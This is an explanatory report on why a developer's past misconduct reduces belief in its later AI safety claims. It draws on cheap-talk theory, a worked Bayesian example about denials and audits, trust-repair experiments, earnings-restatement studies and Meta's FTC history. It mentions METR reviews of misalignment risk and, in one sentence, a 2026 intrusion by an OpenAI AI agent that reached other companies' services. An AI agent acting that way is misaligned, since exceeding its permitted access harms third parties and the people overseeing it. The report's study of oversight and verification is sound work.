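# How a Developer's Past Misconduct Affects Belief in Its Later Safety Claims

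## Why outsiders rely on a company's record

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) regularly make safety claims, which are statements that a system is safe, that a safeguard works, or that a risk is low. They also issue denials, which are statements that an alleged act or failure did not happen or was not the speaker's fault. Legislators, regulators, customers and the public have to decide how much to believe these statements but can seldom test them. They rely instead on the company's track record, meaning what outsiders know of how its earlier statements and promises turned out. If that record includes wrongdoing, they may believe the company's later assurances less, or not at all.

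### What the developer holds

The developer holds the logs of what its models did, the results of its own tests, and any models it has not released. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most third-party assessments use public information and public products. These sources rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When a developer gives an outsider more access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can influence when the work happens, what it covers and what is made public.

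Developers have good reasons for some of their secrecy. They already withhold details of how a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, since a full account would be useful to an attacker. A company may also run some of its most dangerous systems only in-house, and outsiders can't learn what those systems do by testing the public product.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets out its safety case in its *Risk Report* (2026) as a series of numbered claims, such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". Misalignment here means a model's pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend. Readers can follow the argument but cannot rerun the tests, and parts of the public version are redacted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw far more than the public did when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. But METR's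 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers of the assessment therefore still have to take METR's word for what that evidence shows.

Companies' safety claims are often hard to verify. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complained that companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Even a precise claim about a rare catastrophe is hard to check afterwards, because a year without one is almost as likely if the annual risk is one in a hundred as if it is one in ten thousand. So outsiders judge companies on related matters, such as whether a company's account of an incident held up or whether it ran the tests it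 had promised.

Outsiders face a version of what philosophers call the novice's problem of choosing between experts. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge them (including formal credentials), evidence of the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. The first three help only a little with an AI developer, because they depend on data that few people outside the company have seen. A newspaper reader can look into the other two, the company's interests and its record.

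### When a statement carries information

A statement's credibility is how much it increases a reasonable listener's belief in it, so even a true statement can have no credibility. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if an honest and a dishonest speaker can make it equally easily. "Our model is safe" is cheap talk because a careless company can say it as easily as a careful one. The careless company may even have an advantage. Brundage and colleagues point out that responsible developers pay for the safety work behind such claims, while less cautious competitors can make similar claims at lower expense.

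Cheap talk can still inform a listener. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, the sender divides the range of possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value. The more their interests differ, the coarser the intervals. Suppose a developer privately puts a risk at 3 on a scale from 0 to 10 and would like regulators to act as if it were lower. It may say "low", meaning anything from 0 to 4, and a listener who understands the developer's interests will conclude only that the risk is in that range. If their interests differ enough, a single interval covers the whole scale and the report conveys no information.

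A costly signal is an act that would burden a dishonest speaker more than an honest one, so it carries information. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four types. Tying hands means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test and evaluate models, so that backing down would damage the sender's reputation. Sunk costs are incurred at the outset, such as large investments in testing facilities. Installment costs are incurred later, such as the sustained verification of AI systems. Reducible costs are also incurred at the outset, but the sender can offset them over time, as a company might after investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

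A promise binds a company only if somebody would notice a breach. A company can break a pledge to test every model without penalty if outsiders cannot tell whether it ran the tests. A verifiable commitment is a promise that someone outside the company's control can check.

### What goes into a bad record

A company lies when it asserts something it believes to be false. The economists Eilat and Neeman (2023), following earlier work by Joel Sobel, distinguish lying from deceiving. A lie deceives no one if nobody believes it, and a company can deceive without lying, for instance by giving a true account that leaves out the worst part.

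A company can break a promise without having lied, since it may have meant the promise and later failed to keep it. When a company openly revises a promise, it announces the change, ideally before acting on it, so that nobody keeps relying on the old wording. In its Risk Report, Anthropic lists the changes it has made to its safety framework since the previous report, including new thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for help with biological and chemical weapons. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing models for dangerous abilities and for what it will do if it finds them. A critic can fairly object that a promise the company can revise binds it very little. That is a reason to trust its next promise less, but hardly a reason to doubt its statements of fact. An accident is harm that nobody intended, so it is evidence about a company's skill. It is evidence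 about the company's honesty only if the company then describes the accident falsely.

Outsiders know of such events with varying certainty. Misconduct is established if a court or regulator has found it or the company has admitted it, reported if it rests on a news organisation's documents or sources, and alleged if it rests on the word of critics, rivals or plaintiffs. The category depends on who vouches for the fact, not where it appears. A newspaper article about a company's own admission describes established misconduct, while a complaint that a regulator files in court remains an allegation until the court rules. If a company settles with a regulator without admitting the conduct, outsiders can be certain of the settlement's terms but not of the conduct. An allegation also comes from someone with interests, so it should not count for much against the company's credibility unless it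 is credible itself.

### A denial in numbers

Companies sometimes add to their first account of a security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI added four more services to its account of an intrusion by one of its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026). Suppose that a company has disclosed one incident and says it has had no others. Before the company spoke, a listener put the chance of another incident at 30%. A candid company would say "no other incidents" only if that were true, while a guarded company would say it regardless. The listener cannot see which type this company is, so they use its record to estimate how likely it is to be candid.

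Of 1,000 companies in this position, the listener would expect 300 to have had another incident and the other 700 to deny one truthfully. If 90% of companies are candid, 270 of the 300 admit the incident and 30 deny it, so 30 of the 730 denials are false, or about 4%. If only 30% are candid, 90 admit it and 210 deny it, so 210 of the 910 denials are false, or about 23%. The denial therefore lowers the listener's estimate of the chance of another incident from 30% to 4% in the first case, but only to 23% in the second.

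In symbols, let p be the prior chance of an incident and c the share of candid companies. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an incident after a denial is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)].

When c is zero the expression reduces to p, and the denial has told the listener nothing.

Suppose an auditor finds 80% of real incidents and never reports a false one. Among the 910 companies that issued a denial when candour was scarce, the auditor exposes 168 of the 210 false denials and misses 42. All 700 truthful companies pass. Of the 742 companies that pass, 42, or about 6%, have a hidden incident.

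| Share of companies that are candid | Chance of a hidden incident after the denial | After the denial and a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30/730 = 4.1% | 6/706 = 0.8% |
| 30% | 210/910 = 23.1% | 42/742 = 5.7% |
| None | 300/1,000 = 30.0% | 60/760 = 7.9% |

An audit can therefore substitute for a good record. Even if no company is candid and a denial is worthless, a clean audit lowers the chance that an incident occurred to about 8%. An auditor who caught six of every seven incidents would miss 30 of the distrusted company's 210 false denials. A clean audit would then lower that company's chance to 4%, the same as the trusted company's without an audit.

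Past misconduct can affect this calculation in two ways. Evidence of dishonesty, which trust researchers call an integrity failure, lowers c. Evidence of carelessness, or a competence failure, raises p, because a careless company has more incidents to hide or overlook. With p at 50% and c at 30%, the chance of an incident is still 41% after a denial.

The example generously assumes that a candid company knows about its own incidents and that the auditor finds hidden incidents as easily as any others. But a company that has not looked can say "none" in good faith and be wrong. And if a company with something to conceal chooses what the auditor sees, the catch rate for those cases may be far lower. At a 40% catch rate, the auditor misses 126 of the 210 false denials, and the final figure is 15%, not 6%.

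Outside reviews of AI developers can depend on what the company chooses to share. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it redacted nothing. A positive review also means little unless the reviewer sometimes gives negative ones, as METR has. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, the reviewers did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, they agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early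 warning threshold.

### Motive or record

People may also distrust AI companies because of their incentives, regardless of their record. A company that earns money by releasing a model has a reason to call it safe, so people can give that claim less weight even if the company has no record yet. If so, past misconduct may explain much less of the disbelief than it seems to.

US surveys give this objection some support. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) drew on a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 US adults in May 2026. Only 12% agreed that the leaders of US AI companies were generally credible and trustworthy, while 31% agreed that the companies put profit before the public good and 33% agreed that they dismissed or played down legitimate concerns about risk. In a Pew survey covered by The Next Web (2026), 59% had little or no confidence that US companies could develop AI responsibly. Such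 general distrust does not follow from any one company's record, though respondents may have had particular scandals in mind.

The public views some AI companies more favorably than others. In the Harris reputation poll that Axios (2026) published in May, Anthropic ranked 15th among 100 highly visible brands and OpenAI 68th. Both companies make money from the same kind of product, so an industry-wide profit motive cannot explain the gap. Their records might explain it, but so might party politics. OpenAI scored 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against surveillance and weapons uses, had a partisan gap of one point. Americans are also less familiar with Anthropic. In the tracking data that Laughlin reports, 73% had no opinion of it, compared with 44% for OpenAI.

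*Just say what they expect you to say* (Terwel, Harinck and colleagues, 2009) examined the role of motive when the audience is told of no past misconduct. In the experiment, 78 students at Leiden University read an argument for capturing and storing carbon dioxide, attributed either to a group of industrial organisations or to a group of environmental ones. The students rated industry as less honest than the environmental groups. On a seven-point scale, industry averaged 3.03 for honesty when it gave an environmental argument and 3.58 when it gave an economic one, while the environmental groups averaged 4.64 and 3.75. Results for trust were weaker. Speakers who gave the argument that people expected of them gained some trust, but the effect was only marginally significant, and the motives that students attributed to a group did not by themselves correlate with trust in it.

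Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, compared how a scientist's motive and record affect belief in the scientist's claims. First 439 college students and then 199 US adults read claims attributed to named scientists, such as that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. They rated each claim on a six-point scale, in some cases after reading a further sentence about the scientist or the research. Learning that the scientist had fabricated data in an earlier paper lowered support for the claim by 0.79 points among the students and 0.93 among the adults. Learning of a financial conflict of interest lowered it by 0.59 and 0.83, which was not significantly different from the effect of past fabrication. Fabrication in an earlier paper also lowered support about as much as fabrication in the study behind the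 claim. Sloppiness had no reliable effect, with drops of 0.15 and 0.12.

These figures suggest that a suspect motive can do about as much harm as a proven fraud, at least to an individual scientist the reader has never heard of. The result for sloppiness is less certain, because participants were told that National Science Foundation investigators had found the fraud, while the sloppiness was presented as the opinion of the scientist's peers. Sloppiness may have had little effect because the evidence for it was weak.

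Motive and record are also hard to separate in principle, because listeners infer a speaker's motives from its record. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who is unsure of a speaker's motives and can learn about them only from what the speaker does. The speaker becomes credible by repeatedly providing accurate and valuable information. But a speaker can also benefit from building a good reputation and then exploiting it to deceive the listener, so a clean record is weakest as evidence when the stakes are much higher than any the company has faced before.

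What a company can do about disbelief depends on whether listeners distrust its record or its commercial interest. Years of accurate statements may repair the record, but the commercial interest remains, so a company distrusted for that interest will need outside checks however well it behaves. To tell the two causes apart, a researcher could give listeners identical denials from two companies with the same commercial stake, only one of which a court has found to have misled the public. If listeners believed both equally, that would point to motive. Comparing the same denial from a company and a charity, neither with any known past, would show how much motive alone affects belief. Outside the laboratory, the most useful evidence would come from tracking belief in one company's statements before and after a finding against it, along with belief in a close rival's statements over the same months.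 A drop for only the company with the finding would point to its record, because a general loss of trust in AI would lower belief in both.

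## Experiments on apology, denial and later trust

Research on trust repair examines whether people can win back trust after a breach through what they say or do. Researchers usually describe a breach to participants, vary how the accused person or company responds, and measure how much participants would then rely on the accused. Many study competence failures, such as carelessness, separately from integrity failures, such as dishonesty.

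People weigh good and bad conduct differently when judging skill than when judging honesty. Most assume that a skilled accountant can have a bad day but that an unskilled one can't do excellent work by accident, so they treat one success as strong evidence of skill and one failure as only weak evidence against it. They also assume that a dishonest accountant will file plenty of honest returns, because cheating would gain nothing or because somebody is watching, but that an honest one won't cheat at all. They therefore treat a single fraud as strong evidence of dishonesty and years of honest returns as weak evidence against it.

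The psychologists Glenn Reeder and Marilynn Brewer described this asymmetry in 1979, and Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) used it in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* to predict when an apology works. An apology admits guilt and signals that the offender means to do better, while a denial does neither. After a competence failure, the admission should do little harm and the signal should help. After an integrity failure, the admission should confirm that the offender lacks integrity, and people should give the signal little weight.

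### The tax accountant

To test the prediction, Kim and colleagues asked 200 students to play a manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which a recruiter confronted the applicant with an accusation, based only on hearsay from her last firm, that she had filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and others heard that she had done it on purpose. The applicant then either took responsibility, apologised and promised that it would not happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

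In a pilot with 71 other students, the unproven accusation of deliberate misreporting alone cut ratings of the applicant's integrity from 5.11 to 2.14 on a seven-point scale, and willingness to hire her from 4.84 to 2.00. Her response restored much of this loss but seldom all of it.

In a second experiment, 444 students read after the interview that the state accountancy board had investigated and found the applicant either guilty or innocent. The table gives the average ratings from both experiments, with higher numbers meaning more trust.

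| Accusation | Evidence | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know the rules | Hearsay | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
| Did not know the rules | Found guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Did not know the rules | Found innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 | 5.20 | 5.31 |
| Did it on purpose | Hearsay | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
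| Did it on purpose | Found guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |
| Did it on purpose | Found innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 | 4.38 | 5.67 |

When the students had only hearsay to judge by, they trusted an applicant accused of an ignorant mistake more if she apologised, and one accused of a deliberate offence more if she denied it, as predicted. If an applicant denied an honest mistake and was then ruled guilty, her integrity rating dropped to 2.62, about the same as that of an applicant guilty of deliberate misreporting, because lying about the mistake was itself a failure of integrity.

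Students gave a low integrity rating to an applicant who had misreported on purpose, whether she confessed (2.63) or denied it and was then found guilty by the board (2.72). Kim and colleagues call it irrational to penalise false denials so lightly, and suggest that managers may need to create stronger incentives for honesty. But the students were less willing to hire the applicant who had lied, rating their willingness at 2.82, against 4.07 for the one who had confessed. Relying on a company's safety claim is closer to hiring someone than to rating their character, so the hiring ratings are probably the better guide here.

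Those hiring figures also give a rough idea of when a guilty party gains by lying. Denying a deliberate offence raised the score by 0.88 points if the matter remained hearsay and lowered it by 1.25 points if proof emerged. Denial therefore helps on average if the chance of exposure is below 0.88/(0.88 + 1.25), or about 41%. The exact threshold means little because the gain and the loss come from different groups of students, but the reasoning is useful. Outsiders who can check a company's account raise the chance of exposure, and past some point honesty becomes the better policy even for a company that cares only about its image. For a competence failure, apology scored higher than denial whether or not proof emerged.

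The tax return was the same in every version, and only the stated reason for the error differed. While the accusation was still hearsay, an apology for ignorance earned better ratings than any answer to the charge of deliberate misreporting. Anyone accused of dishonesty therefore has a motive to describe the act as a mistake and apologise for that instead.

One objection to the design is that the denial came with an explanation, office politics, and the apology did not. Kim, Cooper and colleagues (2012), in *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups*, checked this with 118 students and found almost the same pattern when they left out office politics. In their main experiment, 673 students rated the applicant alone and in groups of three to six, after five minutes of discussion. Groups' trust was generally harder to regain than individuals', though the difference faded when the applicant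 apologised for incompetence or denied dishonesty. The arguments members heard, rather than pressure to conform, explained the difference. Students who first rated her alone moved towards their group's view, while those who began in a group kept its view when they later rated her alone. Legislative committees and regulators' staff also reach judgements by discussion, so ratings from isolated individuals may make lost trust look easier to recover than it is.

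### Declining to comment

Companies under investigation often decline to comment, sometimes on legal advice. In *Silence Speaks Volumes* (2007), Ferrin, Kim and colleagues added this response to the job interview and showed the film to 102 graduate business students in the western United States. In the new version, the applicant would not say whether the accusation was true, because she thought the details should stay between her and her former firm. Students who had heard that she misreported on purpose rated her integrity at 4.41 after a denial, 3.57 after she declined to comment and 2.22 after an apology. When the accusation was that she misreported out of ignorance, the ratings were 4.21 after a denial, 4.17 after she declined to comment and 4.98 after an apology.

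In a second experiment, 241 undergraduates in Singapore watched staged television news about a chief executive who asked his employees to take a 10% pay cut and promised to give up a stock payout of about the same proportion. They then read an article in which unnamed insiders said that he had received the payout in full. In one version he had known all along that the company couldn't withhold it, and in the other he hadn't. He then either apologised, denied receiving the stock, or refused to confirm or deny it for legal reasons.

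When the accused man was charged with ignorance, refusing to comment led to the lowest integrity rating, 3.60, compared with 3.99 for denial and 4.70 for apology. When he was charged with dishonesty, all three ratings were low, at 2.81 for denial, 2.49 for no comment and 2.27 for apology. The difference between 2.81 and 2.49 was not statistically significant, and denial and no comment scored almost the same on a separate measure, participants' willingness to make themselves vulnerable to him.

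Ferrin and colleagues use the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's work on belief to explain why refusing to comment worked poorly. Gilbert found that people tend to accept a claim as they understand it and reject it only afterwards, if they have the time and a reason. A refusal to comment gives them no reason to reject an accusation, so they keep believing it. Many of the Singapore students considered the executive's refusal fairly legitimate, but this did not make them trust him more. Ferrin and colleagues regard this as a bias, since a refusal to comment is not in itself evidence of guilt. A company can therefore lose public trust by staying silent even when it has a sound legal reason to do so.

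### A company accused of bribery

Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, tested whether a company's denial can repair trust even when there is good evidence against it. In the study, 282 students at Lund University in Sweden read two newspaper articles about Renergi, a fictional Swedish energy company whose executives were suspected of bribing foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version, investigations were still under way and the supposed recipients all denied taking money. The strong-evidence version included a still from hidden-camera footage of an Indian official accepting a bribe from a Renergi executive. In the second article, the company either admitted the bribery and apologised, or dismissed the accusations as groundless.

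Denial led to higher integrity ratings than apology with both weak evidence (3.59 against 2.44 out of 7) and strong hidden-camera evidence (3.16 against 2.43). The researchers had expected denial to do better with weak evidence but apology to do better with strong evidence. With weak evidence, students who read the denial were also more willing to rely on the company (3.14 against 2.42) and thought it more able (4.06 against 3.19). With strong evidence, denial and apology did about equally well on these two measures.

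Trust was higher after denial than after apology in these results, but denial did not restore it. Nearly every average was below the midpoint of the scale. The students rated even the strong evidence only 4.84 out of 7 for strength, so many of them still had room for doubt. They also never learned that the company was guilty, whereas Kim's students learned of guilt from the accountancy board. Fuoli and colleagues add that Swedes have unusually high trust in their courts and see little corruption at home, which may have made a Swedish company's denial easier to believe.

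The researchers also measured each student's general distrust of corporations. More distrustful students were slightly less willing to rely on Renergi, but they did not rate its ability, benevolence or integrity significantly lower. In this scenario at least, the accusation and the company's response mattered more than the students' opinion of business in general.

Earlier research on corporate crises had mostly favoured apology. Fuoli and colleagues point out that many of those studies used accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products, which people probably treated as competence failures. In some studies, the company also did more than apologise. In one, it offered to pay the victims' medical bills, so its better rating may not have been due to the apology alone.

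That explanation does not cover the experiment in *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* (Brühl, Basel and Kury, 2018), which had 368 participants and also dealt with an ethical failure. It compared apology with excuse and with refusal (rejecting the charge). Participants found apology more credible than either alternative, which raised trust, but they also held the apologising organisation more responsible for the failure, which lowered trust.

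The two results are compatible if the balance between these effects varies by case. A denial helps only if people believe it, and Renergi's denial kept some credibility because the evidence fell short of proof and the company had no known history of lying. If a company had already issued false denials, people would presumably be less likely to believe its next one, and denial would lose the advantage it had at Lund. Neither experiment tested this, since both gave participants a single scandal to judge.

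Listeners also respond to features of a denial that have no bearing on its truth, such as sympathy, which is easy to fake. In *Denial and Empathy* (2019), 240 students at a university in the southwestern United States read about a boss whose dishonesty had deprived them of a promotion or the whole firm of its bonuses. The boss either apologised for the dishonesty or denied it, and in half the versions also expressed understanding of the student's anger. This sympathy raised trust, and a sympathetic denial markedly raised ratings of the boss's integrity.

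### After a lie

In the experiments above, participants judged a stranger's response to one accusation. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) followed trust over repeated dealings, which is closer to the position of a regulator who must decide whether to believe a company again. Participants played several rounds of a game in which they received $6 each round and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled it to $18, and the partner then chose how much to send back. If the partner will return either $9 or nothing, a player interested only in money should pass the $6 when the chance of getting $9 is better than two in three. Passing is therefore a demanding measure of trust, based on what people do rather than what they say they would do.

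The researchers controlled the partner's moves, so every participant saw the partner return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later round. Before the first two rounds, half of the participants also received messages from the partner saying that a substantial sum would come back. After the second round, some participants received a promise to behave better, an apology, or both. The apology admitted fault and expressed regret but offered no compensation.

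Participants who had not received false messages regained trust after a steady run of fair returns, and a promise made the recovery faster. Participants whom the partner had deceived never fully regained trust, even after a promise, an apology and the same run of fair returns. Deception also made the promise less effective at speeding recovery. Both groups had seen the same selfish moves and the same later good conduct, so the deception caused the lasting difference in trust.

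The result fits the probability example in the previous section, where evidence of dishonesty lowered the value of a later denial. It is also compatible with Kim's finding that a false denial of deliberate misreporting barely changed integrity ratings, since that applicant's offence had already marked her as dishonest. In the money game, keeping the $18 was selfish but broke no promise unless the partner had made one. The false message, which did lasting damage, was the first clear sign of dishonesty.

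"Never" here means within one laboratory session. Schweitzer and colleagues could not show whether trust would have returned after months of fair dealing, or whether people would forgive a company that replaced the managers who lied. The participants' partner also improved immediately and completely, which is about the most favourable case for recovery, and participants could see the partner's record in every round. A developer's statements about unreleased models or internal incidents don't give outsiders such regular chances to confirm good conduct, so trust in the developer should recover more slowly.

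### Earlier crises

Coombs and Holladay (2001), in *An Extended Examination of the Crisis Situations*, gave participants accounts of an organisation in a crisis and varied the information about its past. A bad record lowered the organisation's reputation and made participants hold it more responsible for the new crisis. Coombs and Holladay compared a bad record to Velcro, because further damage sticks to it. A good record gave the organisation no more protection than no record at all.

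Coombs (2004), in *Impact of Past Crises on Current Crisis Communication*, found that a history of similar crises hurt an organisation's reputation even when the new crisis was largely an accident. Coombs therefore advises organisations with such a history to respond to an accident more generously than the accident alone would require, for instance by accepting responsibility.

The one-sided effect of the record resembles the asymmetry that Reeder and Brewer described for honesty, and it suggests that a company can't rely on years of good behaviour to protect its reputation. But reputation is a broad measure. A person can think less of a company and still believe its statement that a particular valve failed, especially if a regulator is going to inspect the valve. Coombs's experiments therefore support the view that past misconduct affects how people judge a later event, but they are weaker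 evidence that it lowers belief in a later factual claim.

### Penance and monitoring

If words do little to restore trust after dishonesty, a company may try actions instead. *Understanding the Effects of Substantive Responses on Trust Following a Transgression* (Dirks, Kim and colleagues, 2011) reports four experiments on penance, in which the offender accepts a loss, and regulation, in which the offender accepts controls meant to prevent a repeat. In two of them, participants played a money game with a simulated partner who, at a set point, kept everything the pair had earned. The other two involved a chief executive who broke a promise to share his employees' pay cut.

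Penance, regulation and apologies all restored trust, but only to the extent that participants took them as signs of repentance. Such signs had more effect after a competence failure than after an integrity failure, so costly acts have some of the same limits as words. This suggests that a new safety board or a large donation will do little to restore trust in a company if the public sees it as a way of buying off criticism.

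Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring Trustworthiness after Adverse Events*, studied organisations that submit to monitoring and penalties after a scandal. They call this posting a hostage, because the organisation hands over something it would lose by misbehaving. People judged the organisation more trustworthy if it had offered these controls itself than if others had imposed them. A voluntary offer is evidence of honesty because inviting inspection is less risky for an organisation that expects to pass. Complying with an order is much weaker evidence, since a dishonest organisation would have to comply too.

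Binding controls can even hinder trust. Schweitzer and colleagues cite work by Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan in which people who had used binding contracts credited their partner's good behaviour to the contract and not to the partner. This may not matter to a regulator, which wants accurate statements and can get them through close monitoring, even from a company whose character nobody trusts. But when the monitoring ends, the years of compliance will have done little to show how the company behaves without it. A company that wants to be believed again without monitoring therefore has reason to volunteer for checks before anyone requires them.

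Brockner and Bianchi (2012), in *Breaking the vicious cycle of low trust in decision-making authorities*, conclude that people react fairly well to an authority they distrust only if it both produces good outcomes and follows fair procedures. Either one alone is much less likely to win them over. A distrusted developer might therefore get little credit for a year without accidents if it had kept its safety decisions secret.

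Two case studies suggest that companies can recover from serious dishonesty, though neither has a comparison group. Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey (2015), in *Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation*, examined a British utility after a scandal over fraud and manipulated data. According to Fuoli and colleagues' summary of the case, an open and cooperative response helped the company in the long run, even if candour can reduce trust at first. *Repairing Trust in an Organization after Integrity Violations* reconstructs the bribery scandal at the German engineering company Siemens, on which the Renergi story was loosely modelled. It finds that stricter internal rules were a suitable way to show outsiders that the company meant to prevent a repeat. The British case may differ from the laboratory results partly because it covers a longer period. Fuoli's students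 judged the company within about 20 minutes, before any investigator could have exposed a false denial.

### What hypothetical scenarios miss

Most participants in these experiments were students, many of them taking business courses, who judged a person or company they had never heard of and would never deal with. They could not ask for documents and lost nothing if they trusted the wrong party. Regulators, by contrast, can demand records, answer for their mistakes, and may have dealt with the company for years. Kim and colleagues expected their findings to hold in longer relationships, but they also cite an experiment by William Bottom and others in which admitting fault restored cooperation better than denial after short dealings, while denial worked better after longer ones.

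The experiments also make participants pay attention to a single accusation and measure their trust immediately afterwards. Outside the laboratory, many people never hear of a scandal or soon forget it. Even with a film and a transcript in front of them, 26% of the students in Kim's second experiment got at least one of four basic questions about the scenario wrong. The factors studied also explain only part of people's judgments. In Fuoli's study, the company's response, the strength of the evidence and general distrust of corporations together explained 15% of the variation in integrity ratings and under 3% of the variation in benevolence ratings.

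These experiments can show which of two responses does better, because participants are randomly assigned to see one or the other. They can't show how large the effect would be for a real company, or how long it would last. None of those described here involved an AI developer, and most measured opinions of character or willingness to rely on someone. They therefore offer only indirect evidence on whether people who know of an AI company's past deception reject its next safety claim, and whether they reject a true claim as readily as a false one.

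### Investors after false accounts

Stock markets supply what the scenarios lack: real companies, established misconduct and people with money at stake. They also allow a fairly direct measure of belief in later statements. When a company announces its earnings, its share price moves according to how far the figure differs from what investors expected. Researchers estimate

R = a + bS,

where S is the earnings surprise as a percentage of the share price, R is the share's return around the announcement after subtracting the market's, and b is the earnings response coefficient. Suppose b is 2. A surprise worth 1% of the share price then moves the price by 2%. If b falls to 1 after a scandal, the same surprise moves it by only 1%, and investors are giving the company's figures half the weight they used to.

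Wilson (2008), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Decline in the Information Content of Earnings Following Restatements*, applied this measure to companies that had restated their accounts, meaning they had withdrawn and corrected published figures. Investors responded less to the earnings these companies reported next. For most companies the effect was temporary, but it lasted longer when the restatement corrected revenue, the figure investors tend to watch most closely. The measure can also fall because investors expect profits to be less stable, so disbelief may not explain all of the decline.

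Investors' belief in Wilson's study recovers faster than the experiments on deception would suggest. Many restatements correct honest errors, which people forgive more readily. Financial reporting also has strong outside checks, which let investors believe a company again sooner. Auditors examine the accounts every year, directors face legal penalties for false ones, and invented profits eventually show up as missing cash. Developers' claims about AI safety have fewer such checks, so Wilson's result is weak evidence that people would believe AI companies again within a few quarters.

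Proven fraud damages trust for longer. Farber (2005), in *Restoring Trust after Fraud*, studied 87 companies that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had identified as fraudulently manipulating their accounts. Before detection, they had fewer outside directors and fewer audit committee meetings than similar companies. Three years after detection, they had a similar level of outside directors and held more audit committee meetings than the others. Yet they had not attracted more financial analysts or more investment from large institutions, which Farber took as a sign that their credibility was still in question. However, the companies that improved their governance had better share returns, even after allowing for their earnings.

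Chakravarthy, deHaan and Rajgopal (2014), in *Reputation Repair after a Serious Restatement*, searched the press releases of 94 companies for actions that might rebuild their reputations. After restating their accounts, the companies directed such actions at customers, employees and local communities as well as investors, and share prices tended to rise when the actions were announced. Neither study could assign reforms at random. Managers who expect business to improve may be more willing to spend money on governance and goodwill, and investors may be responding to that confidence as much as to the reforms. Investors may also pay more for the shares while still doubting what the company says, because they expect closer supervision to prevent another fraud.

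## Meta: repeated privacy orders and later promises about children and chatbots

Meta, called Facebook until October 2021, owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and makes AI chatbots and an AI assistant called Muse. It has settled with the same US regulator twice over its privacy promises and is now fighting a third action. Regulators and juries have therefore had to judge Meta's new assurances knowing how earlier ones turned out, while participants in the trust experiments mostly judged a single scandal.

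### The 2012 order

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices in the United States, charged Facebook with telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly making it public. Facebook accepted a consent order, a binding settlement with penalties for breaking its conditions, which became final in August 2012. According to a summary by the law firm Hunton, Facebook could no longer misrepresent how it protected users' information, and it needed their "affirmative express consent" before sharing more than their settings allowed. It also had to cut off outsiders' access within 30 days after a user deleted information or closed an account, run a comprehensive privacy programme, and have that programme assessed every two years for 20 years.

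When the settlement was announced, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a blog post that the company had made "a bunch of mistakes", but Facebook expressly denied liability in the settlement itself. According to the FTC, Commissioner J. Thomas Rosch dissented partly because he doubted that a settlement with such a denial served the public interest. The denial also left Facebook's past conduct unclear, since the order established only what the company had to do from then on.

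### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm whose clients included Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained Facebook data to target advertisements. The data came from a personality quiz made by an outside developer, Aleksandr Kogan. The quiz collected information about both the people who took it and their friends, so it reached roughly 87 million profiles.

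Facebook had told users that they controlled who saw their information. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook undermined this promise four months after the order became final, when it removed a notice from its main privacy page saying that friends' apps could receive a user's data. Facebook kept sharing the data, even for users who chose the strictest sharing settings, unless they found a separate page for apps and opted out there. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop developers from collecting data about users' friends, but it privately gave existing apps another year. The FTC alleged that some sharing continued until at least June 2018.

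Zuckerberg acknowledged in March 2018 that Facebook had learned from journalists in 2015 about the transfer of data to Cambridge Analytica, and had asked the parties to certify that they had deleted it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, alleged in 2019 that Facebook had nonetheless described misuse of user data as merely a hypothetical risk and told reporters it had found no evidence of wrongdoing. Facebook paid $100 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

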